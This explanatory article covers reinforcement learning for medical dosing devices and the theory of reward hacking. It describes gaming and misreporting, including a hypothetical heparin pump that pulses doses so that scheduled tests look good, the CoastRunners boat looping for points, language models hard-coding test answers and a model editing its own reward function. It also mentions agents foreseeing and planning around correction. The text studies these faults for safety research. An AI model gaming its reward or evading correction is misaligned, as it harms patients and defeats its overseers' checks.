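# Reinforcement learning in safety-critical automation: why maximising a defined reward creates hazards in medicine and beyond

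## How reinforcement learning works and where it meets safety-critical devices

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. RL agents play chess better than any person, and researchers have been trying the same method on insulin pumps, ventilators, surgical robots and cars, where a bad action can injure someone. The agent learns only from the reward. A designer may assume that a pump should never lower a sleeping patient's glucose to a dangerous level, but training does not account for that limit unless the reward or a separate rule includes it.

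### One insulin pump, step by step

Type 1 diabetes destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so patients have to take it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over years. Too much causes low glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to coma or death when severe. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, give the usual safe range as 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). The field's standard score is time in range, the share of time a patient's glucose stays within these limits.

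A closed-loop device connects the glucose sensor and insulin pump that many patients wear. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, describe how the sensor sends a reading to a control algorithm, the algorithm sets the dose, the pump delivers it, and the sensor detects the resulting change in glucose.

The standard mathematical model of such a loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities that link them. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, apply the model to clinical decisions, and its core is a single conditional probability:

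$$\Pr(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t).$$

The formula gives the probability of each combination of next state $S_{t+1}$ and reward $R_{t+1}$, given the state $S_t$ and the agent's action $A_t$ at time $t$. It includes nothing from before time $t$. This assumption, called the Markov property, requires the state to contain all past information relevant to the future. A single glucose reading is not enough, because a patient at 120 mg/dL with three units of insulin still working under the skin is in a very different position from a patient at 120 with none. Designers therefore include more in the state. The controller of Liu and colleagues uses the last half hour of glucose readings, the insulin still active, the estimated carbohydrate and the time of day. Every three minutes, it chooses a dose from 0 to 3.0 units in steps of 0.2.

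A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training an agent means searching for a good policy.

In one pass round the loop, shortly after lunch, the sensor reads 190 mg/dL and rising. That reading and the recent history form the state. The policy selects 1.0 unit and the pump delivers it. Three minutes later the sensor reads 193, which becomes part of the next state, and the reward function turns it into a number. If the designers chose 1 for a reading in range, 0 for a reading above 180 and −5 for a reading below 70, the agent gets 0. The dose may still have been right. According to Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, rapid-acting insulin starts to work after about 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours, which is 20 to 40 decisions later. An agent that looked only at the next reward could not learn the benefit of a dose.

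So the agent maximises the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Because the future is uncertain, the agent uses the expected return. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy: $v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$. Many methods estimate the expected return for each available action and then take the action with the highest estimate.

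The discount factor can determine which dose the agent gives. Take two possible doses for the patient above, with invented consequences. After the smaller dose, the next 20 readings stay above 180 and all later ones are in range. After the larger dose, 10 readings stay above 180, the next 30 are in range, the next 10 are below 70, and all later ones are in range. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the smaller dose has a return of about 82 and the larger about 52, so the agent gives the smaller. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are about 1.2 and 2.9, so the agent gives the larger dose and causes half an hour of hypoglycaemia. The penalty of −5 is the same in both cases, but the low begins two hours, or 40 steps, after the dose, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward 40 steps away counts for about 1.5 per cent of its undiscounted value.

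### Where the agent gets its experience

In the textbook version, the agent learns by trial and error on the real system (online learning), so it must take some actions whose results it can't yet predict (exploration). Liu and colleagues use Thompson sampling for this. For each dose, the controller estimates the average reward and how uncertain that average is. It draws one random number from each estimate and gives the dose with the highest draw. Draws for a dose with few trials vary widely, so the controller sometimes picks that dose and learns its effect. On a patient, this would mean giving a dose of insulin partly because its effect is unknown.

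That is why free trial and error is ruled out for most treatment. Researchers explained in Medical Xpress (2023) that it could expose a real patient to unsafe insulin doses. Zhao (2026) writes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that most healthcare RL learns from old records "because unsafe exploration is unacceptable".

One way round the problem is to let the agent make its mistakes on simulated patients. For type 1 diabetes, researchers usually choose the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of virtual patients with different metabolic parameters, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for testing control algorithms. Liu and colleagues simulated each virtual adult for 44 days, using 30 to warm up the policy and 14 to score it. They did no experiments on people because dosing errors would be dangerous. Their virtual patients ate four meals at set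 hours, ranging from a snack with 15 grams of carbohydrate to a lunch with 70 grams. Real patients skip meals, get ill and exert themselves unexpectedly. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues warn that virtual cohorts can't fully reproduce that kind of variation, and a policy trained only on simulated patients may do badly when the conditions of use differ from those of training (distribution shift).

The other way is offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from recorded treatment and tries nothing itself. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) presents an agent that learned insulin dosing from the records of 5,228 patients. On 920 other patients, the agent's estimated reward averaged 0.0, compared with −1.29 for the clinicians. In an external validation on 649 patients, the agent averaged −0.63 and the clinicians −1.02,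 so the agent's margin shrank from 1.29 to 0.39. The agent's rewards are all estimates of what its doses would have done.

Such estimates are hard to get right because, as Zhao explains, clinicians may have acted on information that the records don't contain. If doctors gave more of a drug to patients who looked ill in ways nobody wrote down, the drug will look harmful in the data. An agent may also come to favour rare actions, which have the fewest cases to learn from. Cautious offline algorithms keep the policy closer to what the data cover, but they can't recover a causal relationship that the data don't identify.

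### Hazard, harm and risk

Device engineers take their terms for what can go wrong from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Manufacturers cite it when they seek permission to sell a product, as Siemens did for a heart-imaging program that the FDA (2023) cleared. In the standard, *harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. It can lead to harm through a *hazardous situation*, in which people are exposed to the hazard. *Risk* combines the probability that harm occurs with how severe it would be.

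The insulin in a pump's reservoir is a hazard even when the pump works perfectly. A hazardous situation arises if the controller delivers three units to someone who is about to go running, and exercise lowers their glucose further. The runner may feel shaky and eat something in time to avoid harm. If they don't, the harm could be a seizure or a fall. Risk depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so a very rare overdose can still pose a greater risk than a slightly high reading every day.

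A learned policy can be hazardous even when no component fails. The software may meet its specification, and the reward may even increase while the patient does worse, a problem known as reward hacking.

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure or misbehaviour can kill or seriously injure people. The label depends on how the system is used, whatever its algorithm. An agent that opens a valve may be safety-critical when one that words reminders to take a tablet is not, even if the two share most of their code. Zhao similarly distinguishes policies that only suggest hypotheses, policies that advise a clinician and policies that control a device, and argues that more immediate and less reversible actions should require stronger evidence.

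### What the pumps on sale use instead

Automated insulin pumps are an established product, and their controllers use older engineering methods. The simplest follow fixed rules, such as a set number of units of insulin per gram of carbohydrate. Some research systems extend these rules with "fuzzy logic", which encodes a physician's rules of thumb in a form that other physicians can read and adjust.

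Feedback control reacts to the error $e(t)$, the gap between the glucose reading and its target. The common form is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which Medtronic's MiniMed 670G pump uses:

$$u(t) = K_P\, e(t) + K_I \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau + K_D\, \frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

The insulin rate $u(t)$ depends on the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing, and an engineer can explain what each of the three constants does. The weakness is that PID control acts only after glucose has left the target, and insulin delivered under the skin works slowly.

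Model-predictive control (MPC) uses equations for how glucose responds to insulin and food to forecast glucose levels under different dosing plans. It gives the first dose of the best plan, then repeats the calculation at the next reading. In a randomised crossover study that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite, where each participant used both controllers, MPC kept glucose in range 74.4 per cent of the time and PID 63.7 per cent, with no significant difference in time below 70 mg/dL. However, MPC performs worse when its equations don't fit the patient.

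MPC and RL both optimise a number, but they differ mainly in when they do so and in what people can inspect afterwards. An MPC device solves its problem afresh at every step with a model that engineers wrote, and they can build in an insulin limit that every plan must meet. An RL agent optimises during training and stores the result, often as the weights of a neural network. Deep RL is attractive because, as *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) explains, it needs no prior physiological knowledge to build a model of glucose dynamics. However, nobody can tell from the weights what dose the policy will give in a state it has rarely encountered.

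The pumps already on sale are also hard to improve on. The review by Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cites a meta-analysis of 65 randomised trials with 3,623 participants, in which automated insulin delivery raised time in range by about 12 percentage points. Most of these systems are hybrids, which adjust insulin by themselves but still need the user to announce meals. The simulation results of Liu and colleagues look modest by comparison. Their RL controller, with a safety filter around it, averaged 83.75 per cent of the time in range and 8.83 per cent below 70 mg/dL, against 77.58 and 21.76 per cent for a PID controller. That PID controller was a weak baseline, because it left simulated patients hypoglycaemic for more than a fifth of the time. In a pilot study in people, described in the same review, glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 1.8 per cent of the time under an established MPC algorithm.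 The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but beating the simulated PID controller is weak evidence that the learned policy would beat a good pump.

### Research, trials and products

Most medical RL has never been used on patients. Zhao finds many policies developed on old data, commonly from one or two intensive-care databases, but few studies that test them in care. The best-known of these policies is the AI Clinician, a sepsis system that learned from hospital records. Surgical RL is at an earlier stage. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, reviewed 220 studies, mostly in simulation, and found no report of an RL policy operating autonomously on a living person. Fewer than 3 per cent of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation aligned with regulation.

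Work on insulin dosing has advanced furthest, but much of it has not been tested in people. The preprint *Zero-shot automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes* (2026) reports that an RL controller kept pigs' blood glucose in range for a high proportion of the time without being told about their meals. It states that human studies are needed before any claim of clinical benefit.

Human trials so far have been small. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports a trial in 16 patients with type 2 diabetes, whose average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (roughly 200 to 155 mg/dL) with no severe hypoglycaemia. The trial had no control group, so some of the fall may have come from closer attention. In *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises* (2024), Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues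 tested a system that adjusts dose recommendations for high-fat meals and for exercise after eating. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used it for 16 weeks, again without a control group, and spent less time with low glucose after such meals.

*New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (University of Virginia Center for Diabetes Technology, 2025) announced a trial in 16 adults of an RL feature that delivers mealtime insulin without any input from the user. Participants try the pump system with and without the feature under supervision, then use the enhanced version at home with remote monitoring. The FDA has approved the feature for the trial but not for sale. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry, *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, lists the study as a randomised crossover trial that is still enrolling.

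Trial and error on real people is easier to justify when a bad action does little harm. In the REINFORCE trial, described in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (2024), an agent personalised text messages that encouraged patients to take their medicines, and electronic pill bottles recorded whether they did. Because the agent chose messages rather than drug doses, a bad choice could annoy a patient but couldn't give them an overdose.

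RL is also used in marketed medical devices, but in a role far from dosing. By December 2025 the FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 AI-based devices, more than three-quarters of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. *A deep image-to-image network organ segmentation algorithm for radiation treatment planning* describes an RL component in two commercial Siemens products for planning radiotherapy. The RL agent finds anatomical landmarks on a CT scan, and a separate network then outlines the organs that the radiation should spare, but neither chooses a treatment. For insulin, *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) still classes RL dosing methods as "emerging research tools", and Al-Dhaleai and colleagues do not identify any of the marketed pumps they compare as running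 on a learned RL policy.

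## Why a reward maximiser overrides limits that its reward leaves out

A nurse who looks after an infusion respects many limits that no doctor wrote into the order. She keeps the dose steady at night when nobody will check it, and she doesn't hold up the patient's antibiotics to do so. When people take such a limit for granted, and it appears in neither the agent's reward nor any rule given to the agent, it is an unstated constraint. The argument that an RL agent will tend to override such constraints runs as follows:

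1. Training selects a policy for its return and for nothing else.
2. The reward leaves out something that people care about.
3. Giving up some of that thing can increase the return.
4. The agent can discover how to give it up, and can act on the discovery.
5. Training therefore tends to produce a policy that gives it up.

The conclusion is only a tendency, and a particular device may be an exception if it doesn't meet one of the premises. But even a very simple agent can meet them all, such as a program that controls one drug and has no information about anything else.

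### A pump that doses for the test

Heparin is a drug that slows blood clotting. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, too much can cause a bleed, and the right infusion rate varies between patients. Hospital staff therefore take blood every few hours, measure how long it takes to clot (the activated partial thromboplastin time, or aPTT), and adjust the rate to keep the result within a target range.

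Researchers had already tried using RL to dose heparin, aiming to keep patients' clotting in the target range for as long as possible. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) suggests that, among other possible faults, an autonomous version that kept learning could "stumble on a strategy of giving pulses of heparin" immediately before each measurement. The test results would look good, but the patient's clotting would be out of control between tests.

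An example with invented numbers shows why an agent would learn this. Suppose the ward tests the patient every six hours, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each result in range and 0 otherwise. Under steady dosing, the patient is in range for 80 per cent of hours and at 80 per cent of tests, so the average reward is 0.8 per test. Under pulsed dosing, the patient is in range for only one hour in six, but the test always falls in that hour, so the average reward is 1.

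| Average per day | Steady dosing | Pulsed dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in range, out of 4 (proxy reward) | 3.2 | 4 |
| Hours in range, out of 24 (true reward) | 19.2 | 4 |

Pulsed dosing raises the proxy reward by a quarter and cuts the true reward by almost four-fifths. The discount factor makes no difference, because pulsed dosing earns more proxy reward on average at every test.

The agent can learn this strategy without understanding what a blood test is. If its state includes the time since the last test, training will make large doses late in the cycle more common, because they earn a reward more often than large doses early in it. The strategy depends on predictable tests. If a share $p$ of the tests came at random hours, pulsed dosing would give in-range results in $1 - \tfrac{5}{6}p$ of all tests on average, and steady dosing would earn more once $p$ passed 0.24.

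This pump is hypothetical. Challen and colleagues called such problems "merely theoretical in medicine" at the time, although researchers had already seen them in machine learning test environments.

### Why rewards leave things out

Fixing the heparin reward by counting hours in range instead of tests in range would require hourly blood tests, because a device can compute a reward only from what it measures. Those tests would be expensive and unpleasant, so a more careful designer would face the same gap.

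Rewards have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing an AI system to drafting a contract, since both turn a broad intention into a structure that guides somebody or something else. Economists have long recognised that contracts leave some situations uncovered, because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through every case takes effort. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) lists the matching reasons for rewards: designers make mistakes, some of what people value is hard to measure, and engineering is expensive.

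*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a reward for treating sepsis that gives +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, but leaves out secondary aims such as a shorter stay or a lower cost. Challen and colleagues imagine a ventilator that keeps a patient's oxygen up in the short term but causes lasting lung damage. A designer who notices an omission like this can add a penalty for it, but that does nothing about the omissions nobody has noticed.

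Medical expertise helps in designing a reward, but Riachi and colleagues warn that it can't rule out a faulty one. A designer who knows what the goal means in ordinary language still can't always predict how an agent trained on a given reward will behave, because that also depends on the patient's physiology, the learning algorithm and the experience missing from the data.

### When an omission does damage

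Leaving something out of the reward is harmful only if the agent can gain by sacrificing it. This happens when what is rewarded and what is left out draw on the same resource. In a heparin example, also from Challen and colleagues, managing the infusion closely enough to maximise time in range could delay the patient's other medicines.

Suppose a nurse has 60 minutes for one patient and spends $x$ minutes on heparin and $y$ on the other medicines. Let the patient's welfare be $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, so that each extra minute on a task does less good than the one before. With 10 minutes on heparin and 50 on the rest, welfare is 10.2. Now suppose an agent plans the nurse's time and its reward depends only on $x$. As the agent moves minutes to heparin, welfare rises to 11.0 at 30 minutes each, and anyone checking up to that point would see the patient's care improve. Welfare then falls to 7.7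 as the agent continues until heparin takes the whole hour and the patient gets no other medicine.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system optimising over $n$ variables, when its objective depends on only $k$ of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, he added, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

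Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out conditions under which this always happens, not just often. In their model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. People want more of each, so their utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. $C(s)$ also rises with every attribute, so the resource limit $C(s) \le 0$ stops people from having unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value, $b_i$. The designers give the agent a proxy utility $\tilde{U}$ that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. The agent then changes the world bit by bit and eventually pushes $\tilde{U}$ as high as the resource limit allows.

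Their first theorem concerns where this process ends. If the world settles at a final state $s^*$, then

$$s_k^* = b_k \quad \text{for every omitted attribute } k.$$

To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor in the final state. The agent could lower it slightly and use the shared resource this frees to raise a rewarded attribute. That would increase the proxy utility, so the state could not have been final.

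An attribute at its floor may not matter much, so the second theorem deals with how bad the result can be. Pick any level of utility $u$, however low. If the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimising the proxy will eventually bring people's utility down to $u$ or below. This holds for every $u$ and every continuous, increasing proxy that omits something, provided that the set

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

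is compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$. Loosely, if someone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it must become either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse: without compactness, the guarantee fails.

The set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ is compact, so one state in it has the highest proxy score. From that state, the agent can lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resource to raise a rewarded one. The new state scores higher than any state in the set, so it lies outside the set, where utility is below $u$. An agent that keeps raising its score will therefore end up outside the set too.

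The theorem holds whatever algorithm the agent uses, but its assumptions are strict, and they show which omissions are safe. If an attribute doesn't compete for the shared resource, the agent gains nothing by lowering it. If the attribute can't fall far, as with the nurse's minutes, which can't go below zero, the loss is limited. If training stops early, people may keep the gains and avoid the losses. In the nurse example, an agent that stopped at 30 minutes would have done only good.

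Many imperfect rewards cause no trouble. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei acknowledge that training on an easily measured proxy often works well, and in simulations by Alexander Pan and colleagues, some flawed rewards did no damage. But it is hard to tell in advance which flaws are harmless, because a small flaw can do as much damage as a large one.

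*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with a simple example. An agent can reach a terminal goal, which its designers want, or wait at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step on the way. The proxy gives a large reward $M$ for the terminal goal and, by a slight error, $M/20$ for the instrumental goal. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the round trip took 100 steps, going for the terminal goal would earn an average of about $M/100$ per step, while waiting at the instrumental goal would earn $M/20$ per step. The agent that maximises average reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal and never reaches the terminal one.

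A hospital might give an agent a large reward for sending a patient home and a small one for each hour of stable readings. The agent could then keep the patient in bed because the hourly rewards can add up to more than the reward for discharge. The mistake here is an added reward rather than a missing one, and a designer could overlook it because each hourly reward is small. Leaving an attribute out of the reward can also do severe harm in medicine, where letting that attribute fall to its lowest level may mean kidney failure or death.

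### Whether a trained agent pursues reward

Everything so far has treated the agent as a reward maximiser. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks people draw the wrong conclusions from this description. His *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training on a reward doesn't generally produce an agent whose goal is to get reward.

His case rests on how the algorithms use the number. In a basic policy-gradient method, each update to the policy's weights $\theta$ looks like this:

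$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If a high return $G_t$ followed the action $a_t$, the update makes that action more likely in similar states. The reward only affects how much the weights change. After training, the policy can run in a pump that contains no reward function.

Turner illustrates this with a robot that learns to put away rubbish, with a person pressing a reward button whenever it succeeds. Training strengthens whatever the robot was computing when it spotted the rubbish and picked it up. The robot has never pressed the button itself, so training has not strengthened any tendency to press it. Turner would call the robot a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. He answers the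 objection that training selects for agents with high reward by pointing out that evolution selected for reproductive success and still produced people with many other aims. Selecting for reward equally selects for anything that goes along with it, such as reaching the rubbish.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment on the essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time. Lukas Finnveden added that this pressure would persist wherever the reward always differs slightly from the task, for instance because a human judge sometimes rewards the wrong thing.

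Whether an agent treats reward as a target also depends on the type of algorithm. Turner later limited his essay to methods that learn a policy by gradient updates and don't use a model to plan ahead. A planner that predicts each option's reward and picks the option with the highest does use reward as a target while it acts. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern has argued that a broad range of RL algorithms do the same.

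The heparin argument holds whichever side of this dispute is right, because it does not require the agent to seek reward. A policy that gives a large dose in the sixth hour after each test can be a fixed habit that contains no representation of reward. Training selected the habit because it scored well, and the patient is no safer than if the agent were seeking reward. Turner draws a similar distinction in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He agrees that language models often find unintended ways to satisfy a specification, such as writing the expected answers to a software test directly into the code, but he denies that they seek reward for its own sake. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards editing its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

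Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models learn what "reward" means before their RL training begins. One reader replied that recent models seem to aim at whatever counts as solving the task, which is closer to the reward than to what the user intended. A dosing policy trained only on glucose readings or clotting times has no prior concept of reward.

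His account does affect what engineers should expect when conditions change. If the ward began testing every four hours, an agent that really pursued reward and could plan would move its pulses to the fourth hour. A policy that habitually dosed in the sixth hour after a test would never reach that hour, and might give no heparin at all. Both would endanger the patient, but only the first could produce a run of good test results that hid the danger.

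### What a narrow set of actions prevents

An agent can't sacrifice something that its actions don't affect. A pump that sets only the heparin rate, for example, can't cancel an X-ray. Riachi and colleagues point out that medical RL has mostly used agents with similarly narrow control, which choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis or decide when to wean a patient from a ventilator. They expect new faults as agents control more decisions. An agent that also decided which tests to order might avoid regular blood tests, because a test could reveal a worsening infection and bring a negative reward.

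A short list of actions does offer protection, but it can still allow a great many policies. A controller needs only a clock and control over one drug to dose in pulses. The insulin controller of Liu and colleagues chooses from just 16 doses, but it chooses 20 times an hour, which allows about $10^{24}$ different sequences in that hour. One of them, the largest dose every time, delivers 60 units, more than many adults with type 1 diabetes need in a day.

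Agents do find odd sequences of actions when those sequences earn reward. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, and assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent, which could only drive a boat, found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 per cent more than human players on average without finishing the race.

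Whether a medical agent would discover pulsed dosing depends on how it learns. An agent that experiments, in a simulator or on patients, may come across it by accident. An offline agent could choose it even if its records contain no pulsed dosing. Riachi and colleagues describe experiments in which offline algorithms overestimated the return of actions missing from their data, and an offline agent can't observe the results of those actions to correct the error.

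### Revising the reward in use

People who notice bad behaviour can change the reward, so a gap in it need not be permanent. Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading RL researchers, base a proposal on this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience over months or years.

In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, a user asks a health assistant to improve their fitness. The reward function combines measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and the system uses those reports to change which measurements it rewards and how it combines them. Silver and Sutton describe this as two levels of optimisation, with the user's feedback at the top and the measurements below. They argue that trial and error can often correct a bad reward, much as people change a target they have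 set for others when they see someone gaming it, but they add that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of RL agents, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that developers can currently correct an agent's behaviour by observing it, changing the reward or the training environment, and training again. He expects this to fail once an AI system can foresee the correction and plan around it, an ability well beyond any pump controller.

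Some of Byrnes's other objections apply to simple agents as well. Feedback is one more measurement, and an agent can exploit it like any other. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, for example, an agent could score well by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Byrnes also argues that choosing among many possible rewards doesn't help if every one of them leads to bad behaviour. The heparin pump has this problem. If every available reward comes from the scheduled test results, no combination of them will show what happens between the tests.

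Revision also depends on somebody noticing the fault in time. Silver and Sutton mention a user who tells an assistant whether a cake was tasty, and a bad cake does little harm. A clinician watching the heparin pump would see one good result after another, and the first sign of the fault could be a stroke.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly revising the reward can work under demanding conditions. At each review, the person has to reward the attributes that matter most at that moment, relative to the resources they use. The agent must not waste resources, so that whatever it takes from an omitted attribute goes to a rewarded one. Without that condition, a person gets the best guarantee by switching the agent off immediately. The agent must also change the world slowly compared with the time between reviews, and must leave people free to change its reward. An insulin controller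 that acts every three minutes makes 3,360 decisions between weekly appointments, and some of them could cause severe hypoglycaemia within hours.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to have the agent keep every omitted attribute exactly where it was, which does not rely on catching the fault afterwards. If the proxy also values the rewarded attributes as people do, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. For the heparin pump, this would mean improving the test results without making clotting less stable between tests or delaying another medicine. The engineers would first have to tell the agent what to leave unchanged, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that list to be long and largely unknown.

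## Reward hacking: definitions, neighbouring faults and experiments

A heparin pump that doses to get good blood test results is reward hacking if it scores well on this proxy reward by behaving in a way that does badly on the true reward. This description is enough for a clear case, but it doesn't specify how badly the agent has to do before its behaviour counts as hacking. It also doesn't specify what makes a number a proxy, since almost any number differs a little from what people want. Researchers have proposed two exact definitions, one with much stricter requirements for a proxy than the other.

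### A proxy that can never mislead

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that a designer could optimise without any risk. Their definition compares two reward functions over a set of policies. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under the two rewards. The pair is *hackable* if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

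$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one return and lowers the other. If the set contains no such policies, the pair of reward functions is *unhackable*, meaning that improving the proxy return can never reduce the true one.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because a higher score never comes with fewer clean rooms.

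A proxy that gets the values slightly wrong can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose the proxy counts every room as 1, but the owner values them at 1, 1.5 and 2. Any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and any single room at most 2, so the proxy never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

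The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and leaves the other rooms dirty, has an expected return of 0.5 on both the true reward and the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 1 on the true reward and 0 on the proxy. The coin-tossing robot therefore scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

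Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite MDP. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F_\pi(s,a),$$

where $F_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that the policy is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$. Each policy is therefore a point in a space with one axis for every pair of state and action, and each reward function has a direction in which return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, there is always some step that goes uphill for one and downhill for the other. When the policies fill a region of the space, an agent can take that step.

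For any finite list of policies in which at least two behave differently, some useful unhackable proxy exists. A hospital choosing among six written dosing protocols could in principle find one, but a hospital training a network with continuously adjustable dose probabilities could not count on one existing. Considering only the policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy would not help the second hospital, because those policies still fill a region of the space of possible policies.

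Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that an incomplete reward does harm assumes a shared resource and strict conditions. Skalse and colleagues assume neither, but they prove only that a harmful change is possible. They call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, which training is unlikely to find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Almost every practical proxy fails their test, so a designer can't use it to tell which proxies are dangerous.

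### Worse than the base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a much less demanding definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They point out that designers usually choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. A traffic engineer might use average speed to measure traffic flow because higher speeds go with shorter journey times when people drive normally. The definition makes this ordinary behaviour explicit as a base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which in a hospital could be the clinicians' existing practice.

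A reward $\tilde R$ counts as a proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the base policy's occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions it visits over time. $J$ is the average reward over that distribution, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did:

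$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R).$$

The correlation condition rules out proxy rewards that were never reasonable. For example, an agent trained on the negative of the true reward would do terribly, but nobody would have chosen it as a proxy. The base policy's performance is the threshold for failure, because designers whose agent does worse would have been better off keeping the base policy.

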